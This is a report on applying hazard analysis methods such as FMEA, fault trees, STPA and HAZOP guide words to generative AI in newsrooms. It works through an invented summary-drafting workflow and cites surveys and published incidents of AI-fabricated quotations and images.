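# Hazard analysis for generative AI in newsrooms and other high-stakes workflows

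## What hazard analysis is and why generative AI makes it harder

Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system can cause harm, done before the harm occurs. Engineers developed its methods for missiles, aircraft and industrial plants, where accidents are too destructive to rely on for finding weaknesses. The result is a written account of what could go wrong, how it could happen, and what would prevent it. Hazard analysis also suits desk work in which a mistake can damage a reputation, lose a court case or mislead a doctor. Some of that work now uses generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or audio.

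The rest of this report uses one example, a newsroom that is invented, as are its figures. An AI tool drafts 200 short summaries a day from source articles. An automated checker compares each draft with its source, and an editor then approves it. Breaking news, which makes up 5% of items, is published without an editor's approval.

### Loss, hazard, failure and cause

Suppose a source article in the example newsroom reports that police questioned a councillor as a witness, but the draft summary reports that police charged her. The checker passes the draft, the editor approves it, and readers see it.

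The loss is the defamatory statement reaching readers. Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook teaches one of the methods described below, count anything a stakeholder finds unacceptable as a loss, so damage to a reputation qualifies, as do death and injury. The councillor is a stakeholder even though she has never used the tool.

The hazard comes a step before the loss, when text cleared for publication contains an unsupported claim. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when outside conditions are unfavourable. The loss may not follow, since the newsroom could drop the story before anyone opens it. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant that releases radioactive material. Whether the release kills anyone depends partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest city. The plant's engineers can't control those conditions, but they can control the release.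 Similarly, a newsroom controls what it clears but has little say over who reads it. A hazard must also be a state that the system doesn't need to be in. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard because aircraft have to fly, and "an AI draft exists" is not one for the same reason.

Failure has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines it as an event in which a component does not operate according to its specification. For example, the checker failed if it crashed and let the draft through unexamined. A cause is anything that helps bring about the hazard. Many causes are not failures, such as an editor having only ten minutes to review forty drafts, or the rule that lets breaking news skip the editor.

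Leveson and Thomas warn against listing causes as hazards. An analyst who starts from "unsupported claim in cleared text" can consider any cause, while one who starts from "editor is distracted" will focus on editors. They advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards for a whole system. Each hazard can then be inverted to give a safety constraint, which is a rule the system must satisfy. In this example, the constraint is that cleared text must contain no claim that its source does not support.

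### Three methods

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst takes each component or process step and asks how it can fail, what effect the failure would have, and how anyone would notice. The US military developed the method in the 1940s and documented it in 1949, according to IEEE's short guide *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, accepts that date but notes that the literature disagrees about both the year and the inventor, with some authors crediting Ford in 1977. NASA used the method on the Apollo and Voyager programmes, and by the 1970s it had reached civil aviation and the car industry. The military's later version, the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), states that it "does not apply to software".

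Fault tree analysis (FTA) works in the opposite direction, from one unwanted event back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the technique for the Minuteman nuclear missile, in 1961 according to Thomas or 1962 according to Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*. The Air Force needed to know which combinations of component failures could lead to an event such as an accidental launch. Boeing, which adopted the technique for aircraft, uses the example of a leaking fuel line to explain why reliability figures were not enough. A reliability analyst asks whether the leak pushes the engine out of tolerance, but a safety analyst also has to consider fire, lost range, and what the aircraft was doing when the power dropped.

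Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is the newest of the three. It is based on STAMP, an accident model that the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson published in 2002. The 2018 handbook explains STPA for practitioners. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst asks who or what controls each process, what information the controller gets back, and when giving, withholding or mistiming a decision would create a hazard. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) reports wide use in aviation, defence and the car industry.

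### Harm without a broken part

FMEA and fault trees trace harm to things that fail. Leveson and Thomas argue that this works as long as the parts operate independently, behave the same way alone as they do in the whole system, and do not act on one another through feedback loops. Electromechanical equipment met these conditions well enough. Software-heavy systems often do not, and they can cause harm even when every part meets its requirements.

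The Mars Polar Lander is one of their cases. Sensors on its legs were to signal touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines. Unfolding the legs also produced false signals, which was expected, but nobody had put this into the software requirements. The software registered a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Leveson finds the same pattern in the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. As pressure rose in a reactor, an automatic system closed the path to the exhaust flare to keep liquid out of it. The system worked as its designers intended, but it also trapped the gas. No physical safety device failed until the reactor burst.

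The illustrative newsroom can go wrong in this way too. At 9:00 an article wrongly states that police have charged the councillor, and at 9:20 the reporter corrects "charged" to "questioned". The tool has already drafted a summary from the 9:00 copy. The checker compares the draft with the same stored copy and finds that they match, and at 9:30 the editor sees the pass mark and approves the summary. The error gets through because the tool receives no signal that the article has changed. A worksheet with a row for each component could easily miss this, because no component failed. The model summarised its source accurately, the checker compared the draft with the copy it had, and the editor followed the procedure.

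The divide is less sharp than advocates of STPA sometimes suggest. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* lists human and software errors among the events that a tree may contain, and an analyst who thought of the outdated copy could draw a box for it. Thomas replies that a fault tree records only what the analyst has already thought of, and that a developer can't tell what to fix from a box labelled "software error". That seems to describe common practice accurately, but it doesn't prove that fault trees can't do better.

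Most of the evidence that STPA finds more causes than older methods comes from the people who built it. Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in every comparison STPA had found all the causes the older methods found, and more, at lower cost. Leveson is more guarded in 2026. She concedes that the very few published scientific comparisons with HAZOP, an older method that looks for deviations from normal operation, have methodological weaknesses. The study she rates highest concerns a fertilizer plant, where an expert HAZOP team generated 436 actions and still missed a valve requirement that contributed to a later hydrogen fire. A single plant is weak evidence that one method is better in general. Newsroom components also fail, as when a feed drops out or a checker times out, and STPA itself counts component failures among its causes. An analyst therefore has reason to use the older methods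 as well.

### How a generative model produces text

The generative component of a workflow is the AI model together with its prompt and settings. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything so far: the instructions, the source article and the draft up to that point. A weighted random draw then picks one token, and the cycle repeats. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the setting that governs the draw, called temperature. If the model gives token *i* a score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the probability of that token is

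*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature concentrates the draw on the likeliest tokens.

In an invented example, the draft has reached "Police have", and at temperature 1 the next word is "questioned" with probability 60%, "arrested" with 30% and "charged" with 10%. At temperature 0.5 the same scores give 78%, 20% and 2%. If each of the 200 daily drafts in the illustrative newsroom contained one such choice, the expected number of people falsely reported as charged would fall from 20 a day to about four. At temperature zero the model should always write "questioned". That helps only because the most likely word is also the right one; if "charged" had scored highest, the model would have written the libel every time.

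No step in this cycle checks whether the finished sentence is true. Putting the source article into the prompt makes faithful wording much more likely, but the model still produces true and false sentences by the same calculation. Three properties of the generative component follow, and each makes the methods above harder to apply.

### No complete specification of correct output

An engineer can specify that a relief valve must open above one pressure and close below another. The Department of Defense standard depends on such specifications because it requires analysts to define failure by "performance parameters and allowable limits for each specified output". Nobody can write such limits for a news summary. An article has many acceptable summaries, and the difference between a good one and a bad one is often emphasis. For example, a summary can get every stated fact right but omit that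 a councillor it names was only a witness.

An editor can write a partial specification that requires every name, figure and quotation to match the source, and software can test much of this. The rest requires judgement, so the analyst has to decide early what counts as a material error, meaning a mistake serious enough to need a public correction or to affect a decision.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes a related difficulty in applying STPA to three AI systems, including the text-to-image tools that artists use for storyboards. People who build and use these tools reported little ability to interpret or directly control what the model does as it generates. The paper therefore draws one boundary of its analysis around making and sharing a particular storyboard, where someone still chooses the prompt, the filters and whether to publish. It also identifies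 a type of scenario that conventional STPA does not usually consider, in which retraining, an update or a new use changes the system's capabilities faster than people can adapt the safeguards. Even a partial specification can therefore go out of date without any change in the newsroom's own procedures.

### Different outputs for the same input

If the newsroom runs one article through the tool twice, it may get two different summaries. A test that finds no errors therefore covers only that run, and an investigator who reruns the input after a bad summary may get a good one. Random token selection explains only part of this variation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the token probabilities also shift between runs, significantly for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligibly for those near 0 or 1.

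Variation between runs is also hard to measure in summaries. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* used multiple-choice questions, where a single letter shows whether two runs agree and whether the answer is right. Comparing the wording of two summaries is less informative, because both can be accurate without sharing a sentence, and a one-word difference can make one of them unsafe to print.

Leveson and Thomas object to failure probabilities for software because such figures assume random failures, and software does not fail at random. This objection applies only partly to a generative component. Its output is partly random by design, so an error rate is meaningful, but the rate applies only to a particular prompt, model version and mix of articles. A tool might make almost no errors on match reports but repeated errors on court cases in which several people share a surname, and a single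 average would hide the difference.

### Errors that read as well as correct text

Machines often show signs of trouble, such as noise, heat or a reading out of range. A false sentence from a language model may show none, because the same calculation makes both its accurate and its false sentences fluent. This is especially true of fabricated content, often called hallucination, which is output that no source supports. For example, "Police charged the councillor" reads just as well when no source mentions a charge.

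FMEA depends on knowing how someone would notice each failure. The 1980 standard uses the term "undetectable failure" for one that the operator has no way to discover. An editor can detect the false charge, but only by checking the source. An editor who reads only the draft and finds it clear and plausible has learned almost nothing about whether it is true.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Thomas recounts, an indicator lamp made a relief valve appear closed, which helped persuade the operators that the reactor was not losing coolant. The lamp worked as designed, but it could not show the true position of a stuck valve. Good prose in a draft can mislead an editor in a similar way if the editor takes it as a sign of accuracy.

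### Benchmarks, red teaming and lists of risks

AI developers look for problems with benchmarks, which score a model on a fixed set of tasks, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A hazard analyst can use the results of both. A benchmark on summarising may suggest an error rate, and a red team may find a kind of error that nobody had listed. Rismani and colleagues criticise existing methods for examining one component, or one sort of interaction, without following the connections between them. For example, a model's score would not reveal that the checker in the illustrative newsroom reads an outdated copy.

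*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) identifies hazards that such tests leave out. It applies STPA to a class of AI tools that help engineers with safety analysis. The hazards include a model call that nobody logs and a report emailed with validation errors unresolved, both of which can occur even if every sentence the model writes is sound.

Most lists of AI risks have a different gap. They do not address how harm comes about, as Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. To help fill the gap, they coded 499 publicly reported incidents by harm, victim and underlying failure. Most incidents arose from how people used the system, including maliciously, and harmed someone other than the user. The researchers acknowledge that public reports are a skewed sample, but the pattern matches the councillor's position and is a reason not to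 test the model alone. Lists are still useful for finding losses, and Rismani and colleagues recommend existing ones for that purpose. The analyst then has to work out how each loss could happen in the workflow being analysed.

Official advice on AI risk overlaps with hazard analysis but does not require it. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, highlights threat modelling, capability evaluations and incident reporting. Threat modelling, a search for vulnerabilities, is the closest of these to hazard analysis. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues for going further, because without a systematic method developers cannot be highly certain that they have missed no significant risk. An analyst using such a method can still leave something out of the diagram or worksheet, but a second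 person can check that record for omissions.

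## Setting the scope: the workflow, the losses and the system boundary

An analyst can only find hazards in the parts of a newsroom that they examine, so the analysis starts by describing what people and software actually do. The official workflow is a poor guide on its own, because staff also use AI in ways that no procedure covers. The analyst then lists who could be harmed and decides where the system ends.

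### What newsrooms use generative AI for

The most detailed figures come from the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* (2025), which surveyed a broadly representative sample of 1,004 journalists in late 2024. At least once a month, 49% used AI for transcription or captions, 33% for translation and 30% for grammar checks or copy-editing. Fewer used it for work closer to the finished story, such as story research (22%), headlines and other parts of articles (16%) and first drafts (10%). The figures include older kinds of automation as well as generative AI and are now two years old.

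Later surveys suggest wider use, though their samples differ too much for a direct comparison. Medianet's *Journalists embrace AI despite rising concerns and threat to jobs, report reveals* reports that 54% of 803 Australian journalists used AI, up from 37% in 2024, mainly to summarise documents, transcribe and do research. Abramo (2026), writing for the public-relations software company Cision, reports that 21% of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets do not use AI, down from 33% a year earlier. The Thomson Reuters Foundation had already found over 80% using it in late 2024, but its respondents had taken its own training courses.

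Most of these uses help a journalist prepare a story. The tool in the illustrative newsroom writes text for readers, which is less common but plausible. Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region for *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*. One described producing ten short versions of a master article and checking each for accuracy. Others described or expected automation of overnight news, weather reports and minority-language bulletins.

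NCTJ's *The use of artificial intelligence in journalism* (2026) contrasts newsrooms, which tend to commission their own tools with built-in restrictions, with individuals, who use products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Some of that individual use is "shadow AI", which *Shadow AI in Journalism* defines as unauthorised or undisclosed use of generative tools in editorial work. In a survey by the transcription company Trint, reported by Digiday, 42.3% of journalists used generative AI tools that their company had not licensed, yet only 17% of respondents named shadow AI as a challenge for newsrooms. Trint has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells licensed tools, but interviews support the general finding. A manager at a public broadcaster told Yu and colleagues that she might use her own AI assistant at work, despite her employer's restrictions, because the official one did not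 meet all her needs.

Shadow AI is hard to find by asking people how their organisation uses AI. In the Reuters Institute survey, story research ranked fourth among the tasks journalists used AI for themselves, but eighth among the tasks they had seen it used for at their outlet. One explanation the researchers offer is that some journalists are uncomfortable telling colleagues they use AI. An analyst who relies on managers and a list of licensed software will probably miss such use. The analyst also has to ask staff about their own habits, without threatening to punish them for the answers.

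### From source article to correction

The table shows the illustrative newsroom's workflow. It includes some jobs that were not in the earlier description. Like the rest of the example, they are invented.

| Step | Who or what is responsible | What goes to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the article | Reporter, then the news editor who publishes it | The article and any later updates |
| 2. Draft the summary | Drafting tool; a product team controls its prompt and settings, and a vendor supplies the model | A draft based on a stored copy of the article |
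| 3. Compare draft and article | Automated checker, which the product team maintains | The draft, with a pass mark or a warning |
| 4. Approve, rewrite or reject | Summaries editor, for about 190 items a day | Cleared text |
| 5. Release | Publishing software | Text on the website, in the app and in a newsletter |
| 6. Correct | Standards editor, who handles complaints | New text and a correction notice |

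A bypass path is any route by which generated output reaches the public without human review. The obvious one here is for breaking news. When the news editor labels an article as breaking, which happens about ten times a day, its summary goes straight from the checker to release. Drawing this route shows that no editor is there to read a warning the checker puts on a breaking item, and the newsroom may never have decided what happens in that case.

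App notifications are easier to forget. Suppose the drafting tool also shortens each approved summary to fit a phone's lock screen. The editor approved "Police questioned a councillor as a witness in a fraud inquiry", and the phone shows "Councillor in police fraud inquiry". Every word of the notification is defensible, but without "witness", readers could take her for a suspect. The 5% figure for items that skip the editor leaves out these notifications, although nobody has reviewed their wording.

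An experiment by Yu and colleagues gives some idea of how much an approved text can lose when it is adapted. They marked two to four pieces of information as essential in each of 12 news articles, then had models adapt the articles for five kinds of reader. The adaptations preserved every article's main idea but kept only about 75% of the essential pieces. Telling the models to preserve the meaning raised that share by about five percentage points. The sample is small, the choice of essential pieces was a matter of judgement, and any shorter version has to leave something out. Even so, editors cannot assume that their approval of an article extends to its adaptations.

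Unapproved tools can enter the workflow at several points. A reporter who asks a personal chatbot for a social media post and publishes it unread has created another bypass path. If the reporter instead has the chatbot write a background paragraph for the article, the news editor will read that paragraph without knowing that a model wrote it. Any fabricated content that survives the edit becomes part of the source. The drafting tool can then summarise it faithfully, and the checker will find that the summary matches the source.

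An analyst can find missing channels by tracing every place where an item from last week appeared, including newsletters, social media posts, smart speakers and partner sites. For each one, the analyst asks who last read that exact version of the text. Repeating the exercise with a correction shows which copies the newsroom forgot to change.

### Who could lose what

Someone who sues a newsroom has already lost something, and so have people who were harmed but can't afford a lawyer. A newsroom listing its own risks, however, is likely to think first of lawsuits and lost subscribers. *Generative AI & Journalism* (Jones, Jones and Luger, 2023), a review that grew out of work with the BBC, groups the risks as editorial, legal and societal. The list is a useful prompt, but many of its entries imply a loss to someone outside the organisation without stating it. For example, "libel and defamation"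 is listed as a legal risk to the publisher, but it also involves damage to the defamed person's reputation.

Going through the stakeholders one at a time gives six losses for the illustrative newsroom:

- **L1, readers:** someone is injured or dies after acting on wrong information, such as the wrong batch number in a food recall.
- **L2, readers:** the public is misled about events or about a group of people.
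- **L3, people written about:** someone's reputation or privacy suffers.
- **L4, sources:** a source loses the confidentiality they were promised.
- **L5, journalists:** someone loses their job or standing over an error they had no fair chance to catch.
- **L6, the publisher:** the organisation loses money or its readers' trust.

Losses to journalists are easy to overlook because journalists work for the publisher. One interviewee told Yu and colleagues about a journalist who had to leave her job after an AI-generated image appeared in a news report. The interviewee pitied her because she had been busy and stressed, but still held her responsible.

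Rismani and colleagues sort losses into three kinds. Safety-critical losses, the traditional concern of engineers, are death, injury, and damage to property or the environment. Performance-related losses arise when a system falls short of people's expectations, or when someone loses money or reputation. Sociotechnical losses cover other harms to individuals and groups, such as lost privacy or unfair treatment. Among the newsroom losses, L1 is safety-critical, L6 is performance-related, and most of the others are sociotechnical.

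Their storyboarding case, in which a filmmaker uses a text-to-image tool to mock up scenes for a client's video, shows why the wider categories are needed. Interviews and a workshop with artists and developers identified six losses. Three were sociotechnical (creativity, diversity and accessibility) and three were performance-related (efficiency, quality and reputation). A conventional safety analysis might have stopped there because none of the losses was safety-critical. The researchers went on to identify three hazards: the artist cannot create a video, the video does not meet the client's requirements, and the video spreads false and harmful information.

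The same case lists the viewer as a stakeholder, but none of its six losses is a viewer being misled or a person being falsely depicted. Rismani and colleagues therefore have to trace the hazard of false information to losses of diversity, accessibility, quality and reputation. The losses came from values that artists and developers had raised, and neither group is likely to speak for a stranger shown in an image.

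The categories are more useful for identifying losses than for sorting them. The researchers class a doctor's loss of credibility as performance-related in a hospital case, but a judge's as an interpersonal harm in an example about predicting reoffending. The analyst has to prevent the same loss under either label. For a first attempt, the researchers suggest listing four to six losses, and no more than ten.

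### Where the system ends

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* recommends drawing the system boundary to include the parts over which the system's designers have some control. A newsroom can choose a generative model, write its prompt and decide what to do with the output, but it cannot change what the model has learned. The rule therefore directs the analysis towards those decisions rather than the model itself.

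For the same reason, Rismani and colleagues drew their boundary for storyboarding around producing and releasing one specific output. They rejected the looser boundary of "use of the demo" because a general-purpose tool has so many uses that an analyst could not tell which hazards anyone could control.

For the newsroom, the specific output is a summary. The boundary runs from writing the source article to correcting every copy the newsroom controls. It includes the reporter's own AI tools, the prompt and settings, the checker, the editors' rota, the notifications and the complaints process. It excludes the model's training, the reader's reactions and other publishers who copy the text. Transcription and translation produce different outputs and need their own analyses.

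The vendor is outside the boundary but can still cause problems, for instance by updating the model overnight. The newsroom can't prevent the update from changing the model's behaviour, but it can ask for notice in the contract and test the new version before using it. Developers still have to analyse their own work. Rismani and colleagues drew two more boundaries for the text-to-image case, one around preparing the training data and one around combining the model with its safety filters.

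If the analyst examined only the model instead, the natural test would be to give it several hundred articles and count the unsupported claims in its summaries. That would be worth doing, but it would not cover the route for breaking news, the reporter's chatbot or a newsletter that still carries last week's error. These problems could remain even if the model scored perfectly. Rismani and colleagues make the same point about software that warns doctors of possible sepsis in premature babies. An audit could find the alerts acceptably accurate, but a baby could still be harmed if a doctor trusted an alert too much or misread it.

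Research on journalism also gives a reason to look beyond the model. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) reviews about 200 works on AI and editorial authority and argues that decisions are shifting from journalists to language models within the newsroom, and from the newsroom to vendors and distribution platforms. Both shifts can happen without an explicit policy. If editors gradually come to accept whatever the tool proposes, testing the tool will not reveal the change.

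The analyst has to consider the stream of summaries as well as each one, because a boundary around a single output can miss harm that builds up across many. If the tool regularly leaves out what tenants say in stories about housing, each summary may be acceptable on its own while hundreds together give readers a slanted picture.

### Hazards and safety constraints

Once the losses and the boundary are settled, the analyst can state the hazards and invert each one into a constraint. Five hazards are enough for a first pass at the illustrative newsroom.

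| Hazard | Losses | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| **H1.** Cleared text contains a claim that its source does not support. | L1, L2, L3, L5, L6 | The current version of the source must support every claim in cleared text. |
| **H2.** Cleared text, in one item or across many, lacks context that readers need to avoid being misled. | L1, L2, L3, L6 | Cleared text must keep the context without which readers would be misled, in each item and across the whole output. |
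| **H3.** An error that the newsroom knows about remains uncorrected in a channel it has used. | L1, L2, L3, L6 | The newsroom must correct every copy it controls and alert people who received copies it cannot change. |
| **H4.** Confidential material reaches a person or system without permission to hold it. | L3, L4, L6 | Confidential material must stay with people and systems that have permission to hold it. |
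| **H5.** The newsroom cannot establish who or what wrote and approved a published passage. | L5, L6 | The newsroom must be able to establish which people and tools wrote and approved each passage. |

In H1, "source" means the article when the output is a summary, and the reporter's notes, documents and interviews when the output is the article itself. H1 therefore also covers a paragraph in the article that came from an unapproved chatbot. The words "current version" matter because the false charge against the councillor in the earlier example came from an outdated copy of the article. A constraint that only required support from "the source" would have allowed it.

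"The model hallucinates" is a cause rather than a hazard, so it does not belong in the table. A simple test is to imagine replacing the component. If people wrote the summaries, the model's hallucinations would disappear, but an unsupported claim could still reach cleared text. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using words such as "unsafe" in a hazard, because they leave the dangerous condition undefined. "The tool publishes inappropriate content" has this problem, since an editor and a lawyer could interpret "inappropriate" differently.

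A constraint is flawed if it names a solution too early. "An editor must approve every summary" would not have prevented the false report about the councillor, because the editor approved it. Requiring the current source to support each summary leaves the newsroom free to consider other measures, such as withdrawing a draft whenever its article changes. Leveson and Thomas also allow constraints that state what must happen if prevention fails. The constraint for H3 is of this kind because it applies once an error is public.

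The middle column provides a check on the analysis. If a loss has no matching hazard, either a hazard is missing or the system boundary excludes the place where the hazard arises. L4, the loss of a source's confidentiality, appears only beside H4, which depends on what reporters paste into their own tools. An analyst who drew the boundary around the model would have found no hazard to match L4.

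## Listing what can go wrong at each stage of the workflow

The five hazards are states the newsroom has to avoid. The next task is to work out how each step of the workflow could cause one. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) does this using a worksheet with one row for each way a step can go wrong.

### What goes in a row

The analyst first writes down the purpose of the step, because a failure mode is a way the step can fail to achieve it. In the illustrative newsroom, the tool's software has to fetch the current version of the article before the tool can draft a summary, so fetching an old version is a failure mode. The cause might be an update that doesn't trigger a new fetch. The effect is what happens as a result, both in the next step and to people outside the newsroom. Here, the draft repeats a claim that the reporter has withdrawn, and readers may believe it.

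The last column records how someone would notice the failure in the current workflow. An analyst who enters a check that the newsroom has only planned will make the risk look lower than it is.

### Guide words for text

When asked how drafting could fail, people may say that the model makes things up and stop there. Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), the plant-safety method mentioned earlier, use guide words to help teams find other failures. The team combines each word with something that is supposed to happen, such as liquid flowing through a pipe. With "no", "more" and "less", the team considers no flow, too much flow and too little. With "other than", it considers a different liquid, and with "late", liquid that arrives after the process needs it.

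The same words work on text with some adaptation. Suppose an article in the illustrative newsroom reads: "Police questioned the councillor as a witness on Tuesday. The opposition leader said she may have known about the missing money."

| Guide word | Error in text | Example in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| No | Omission | "As a witness" is missing. |
| More | Addition | There is a new claim that police searched her home. |
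| Less | Altered certainty | "May have known" becomes "knew". |
| Other than | Wrong attribution | The suspicion comes from the police instead of the opposition leader. |
| Late | Outdated | The opposition leader withdraws the remark at noon, and the summary still carries it at one o'clock. |

These errors need different checks. Software that searches for unsupported claims could catch the invented police search but not the omission, because every remaining word is true. Errors in certainty can also go in either direction. "Police may charge her" is wrong if the article reports that they already have, although this error is less likely to defame anyone than the reverse.

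Guide words also apply to steps that produce no text. They prompt the analyst to consider a check that never happens or a correction that comes a week late.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, used similar prompts to apply FMEA to a text-to-image system. For each function, they asked whether it could be lost, work only partially, go too far or do something unintended. They identified 22 failure modes across six steps for filtering training data. In one, a filter for removing non-English text also removes new English words, or words that particular social groups use. The system might then handle prompts from artists in those groups badly. The researchers were not aware of this problem being widely discussed. They call the analysis a proof of concept, but it shows how a prompt as simple as "goes too far" can help analysts find a failure that few people would think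 of unaided.

### A worksheet for the illustrative newsroom

The earlier workflow table combined retrieval and drafting because the same tool does both, but the worksheet separates them because they fail in different ways. "Sourcing" covers the reporter's work on the article. A full worksheet would have several rows for each stage.

| Stage | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | How someone would notice |
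|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | The article contains a quotation that nobody said. | The summary repeats it, and the person misquoted suffers. | A reporter mistakes a chatbot's paraphrase for a quotation. | The news editor checks it against the recording. Later steps look only at the article. |
| Retrieval | The software fetches an old version of the article. | The draft repeats a withdrawn claim. | An update does not trigger a new fetch. | Nobody would, because the checker reads the same copy. |
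| Drafting | The draft states an allegation as fact. | Readers take an accused person to be guilty. | The model shortens a sentence and drops "alleged". | The checker or the summaries editor compares the draft with the article. |
| Checking | The checker passes an unsupported claim. | The pass mark reassures the editor. If the item is breaking news, the claim goes straight to readers. | The product team tested the checker on wrong names and numbers but not on altered certainty. | The editor compares the draft with the article. For breaking news, nobody does. |
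| Editing | The editor approves a draft without opening the article. | An unsupported claim becomes cleared text. | With 190 drafts in an eight-hour shift, the editor has about two and a half minutes for each. | Nobody would until a reader complained. |
| Release | The phone notification omits "as a witness". | Readers take the councillor for a suspect. | The tool shortens the text after the editor has approved it. | The councillor or a reader complains. |
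| Correction | The correction never reaches the newsletter. | Subscribers go on believing the error. | The newsroom keeps no list of where each summary went. | The standards editor remembers to look. |

The failures listed in the rows for checking and editing cause harm only in combination with a failure from another row. If every draft were accurate, an editor could approve them all without reading them and no harm would follow. Real incidents often involve such combinations. Li and colleagues coded 499 incidents and found hallucination in 56 and improper use in 23. Improper use means that someone used AI for work with professional standards and did not review the output properly. When false AI-generated material reached a court, the researchers usually recorded both, and they judged both necessary for the harm. An FMEA worksheet has no natural place for combinations, which is one reason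 to draw a fault tree as well.

### Sourcing and retrieval

An analyst can test a worksheet against errors that other newsrooms have published. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of these errors in the trade publication Press Gazette. The list can't show how often AI causes errors, since it contains only those that became public. But many entries include the outlet's own account of what went wrong, which is often enough to identify the stage where the error entered.

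In May 2026 several British newspapers and the New York Post published a picture of Thai policemen who had supposedly caught a drug dealer while dressed in drag. The picture came from the Facebook page of a police station, which later confirmed that it was AI-generated. A rule that reporters must have a source would not have prevented this, because the source was official. The illustrative newsroom's checker would not have helped either, because it compares the summary only with the article.

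Publication can also make a bad source look more credible. Canadian outlets published more than two dozen pieces by Daniel Robson, apparently an AI-generated persona. The editor of Policy Options, one of those outlets, told readers that Robson's earlier bylines had reassured the magazine, and called this "a form of trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential".

Two Danish newspapers had trouble at the retrieval stage, and the guide words fit both cases. At Berlingske, in May 2026, a journalist used an AI tool to summarise experts' quotations from an earlier article. The input did not include that article, and the tool invented material. Berlingske removed seven paragraphs, corrected two quotations and suspended the journalist. Politiken's case, a year earlier, fits "other than" because someone used an open AI tool instead of the paper's own tool, which built fact boxes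 from its archive. The box contained errors about an author's books and prizes. Both papers acknowledged that staff had also skipped the required human check. The worksheet therefore needs two more retrieval rows, one for a missing source and one for the wrong source.

Reporters who ask a chatbot for background face a related risk, because the chatbot chooses its own sources. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public-service broadcasters, and the BBC studied how well AI assistants answer questions about the news. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, including serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20% (EBU, 2025). Google's Gemini raised the averages, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for every other assistant.

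The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* describes a study in which 22 media organisations from 18 countries took part. In one outdated answer they found, ChatGPT named Pope Francis as the current Pope several months after his death.

The October 2025 study followed a smaller BBC study that February. Between the two, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% for BBC-specific questions, according to ASIS, an association for security professionals. The 45% figure covers all the broadcasters in the October study. No later round seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covers the EBU's call for AI rules in July 2026, still gives the October 2025 figures. The assistants have changed since then, so the percentages are probably out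 of date, but the problem persists. In August 2026 the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) asked AI models about fake content and false claims circulating online, and several repeated misinformation.

These figures don't measure the error rate of the illustrative newsroom's summaries, because an assistant has to find its sources, whereas the drafting tool receives one article. The study is better evidence about what a reporter's chatbot might add to that article.

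### Drafting

Models are prone to getting quotations wrong when they write or summarise text. At Cleveland.com, a local news site in Ohio, a specialist uses AI to turn reporters' notes into articles. Staff found that the AI was more likely to make mistakes in quotations than in anything else, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) article *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). The specialist and the reporter both check the quotations, and the editor in charge told CJR that no errors had been published.

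Two other outlets did publish quotations that nobody had said. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) retracted an article containing quotations that an AI tool had fabricated and attributed to a software engineer. The reporter had asked a tool to extract exact passages from the engineer's blog post. It refused because the post described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. In a statement published by Aftermath, he said he mistook the resulting paraphrase for the engineer's own words and did not check because he was ill and in a hurry. A colleague who worked on the article had trusted him to supply accurate quotations.

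The New York Times made a similar mistake in April 2026, when it misquoted Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader. According to the editors' note, reproduced in Willison (2026), an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation. The invented quotation called politicians who switch parties "turncoats", a word he had not used in the speech quoted in the corrected article.

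Both errors arose while someone was preparing an article. In the illustrative newsroom, the drafting tool would fetch that article with the errors already in it. The same error can therefore belong in the drafting row of one analysis and the sourcing row of another, depending on which draft the analyst is studying.

*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025) provides more systematic evidence from a student newsroom. For 14 weeks, five student journalists turned web articles into short videos for TikTok. An AI tool built on GPT-4 suggested characters and wrote scripts for them to edit and perform. A researcher acted as editor and reviewed the videos each week. The students made 26 videos, and the newsroom published 16 of them.

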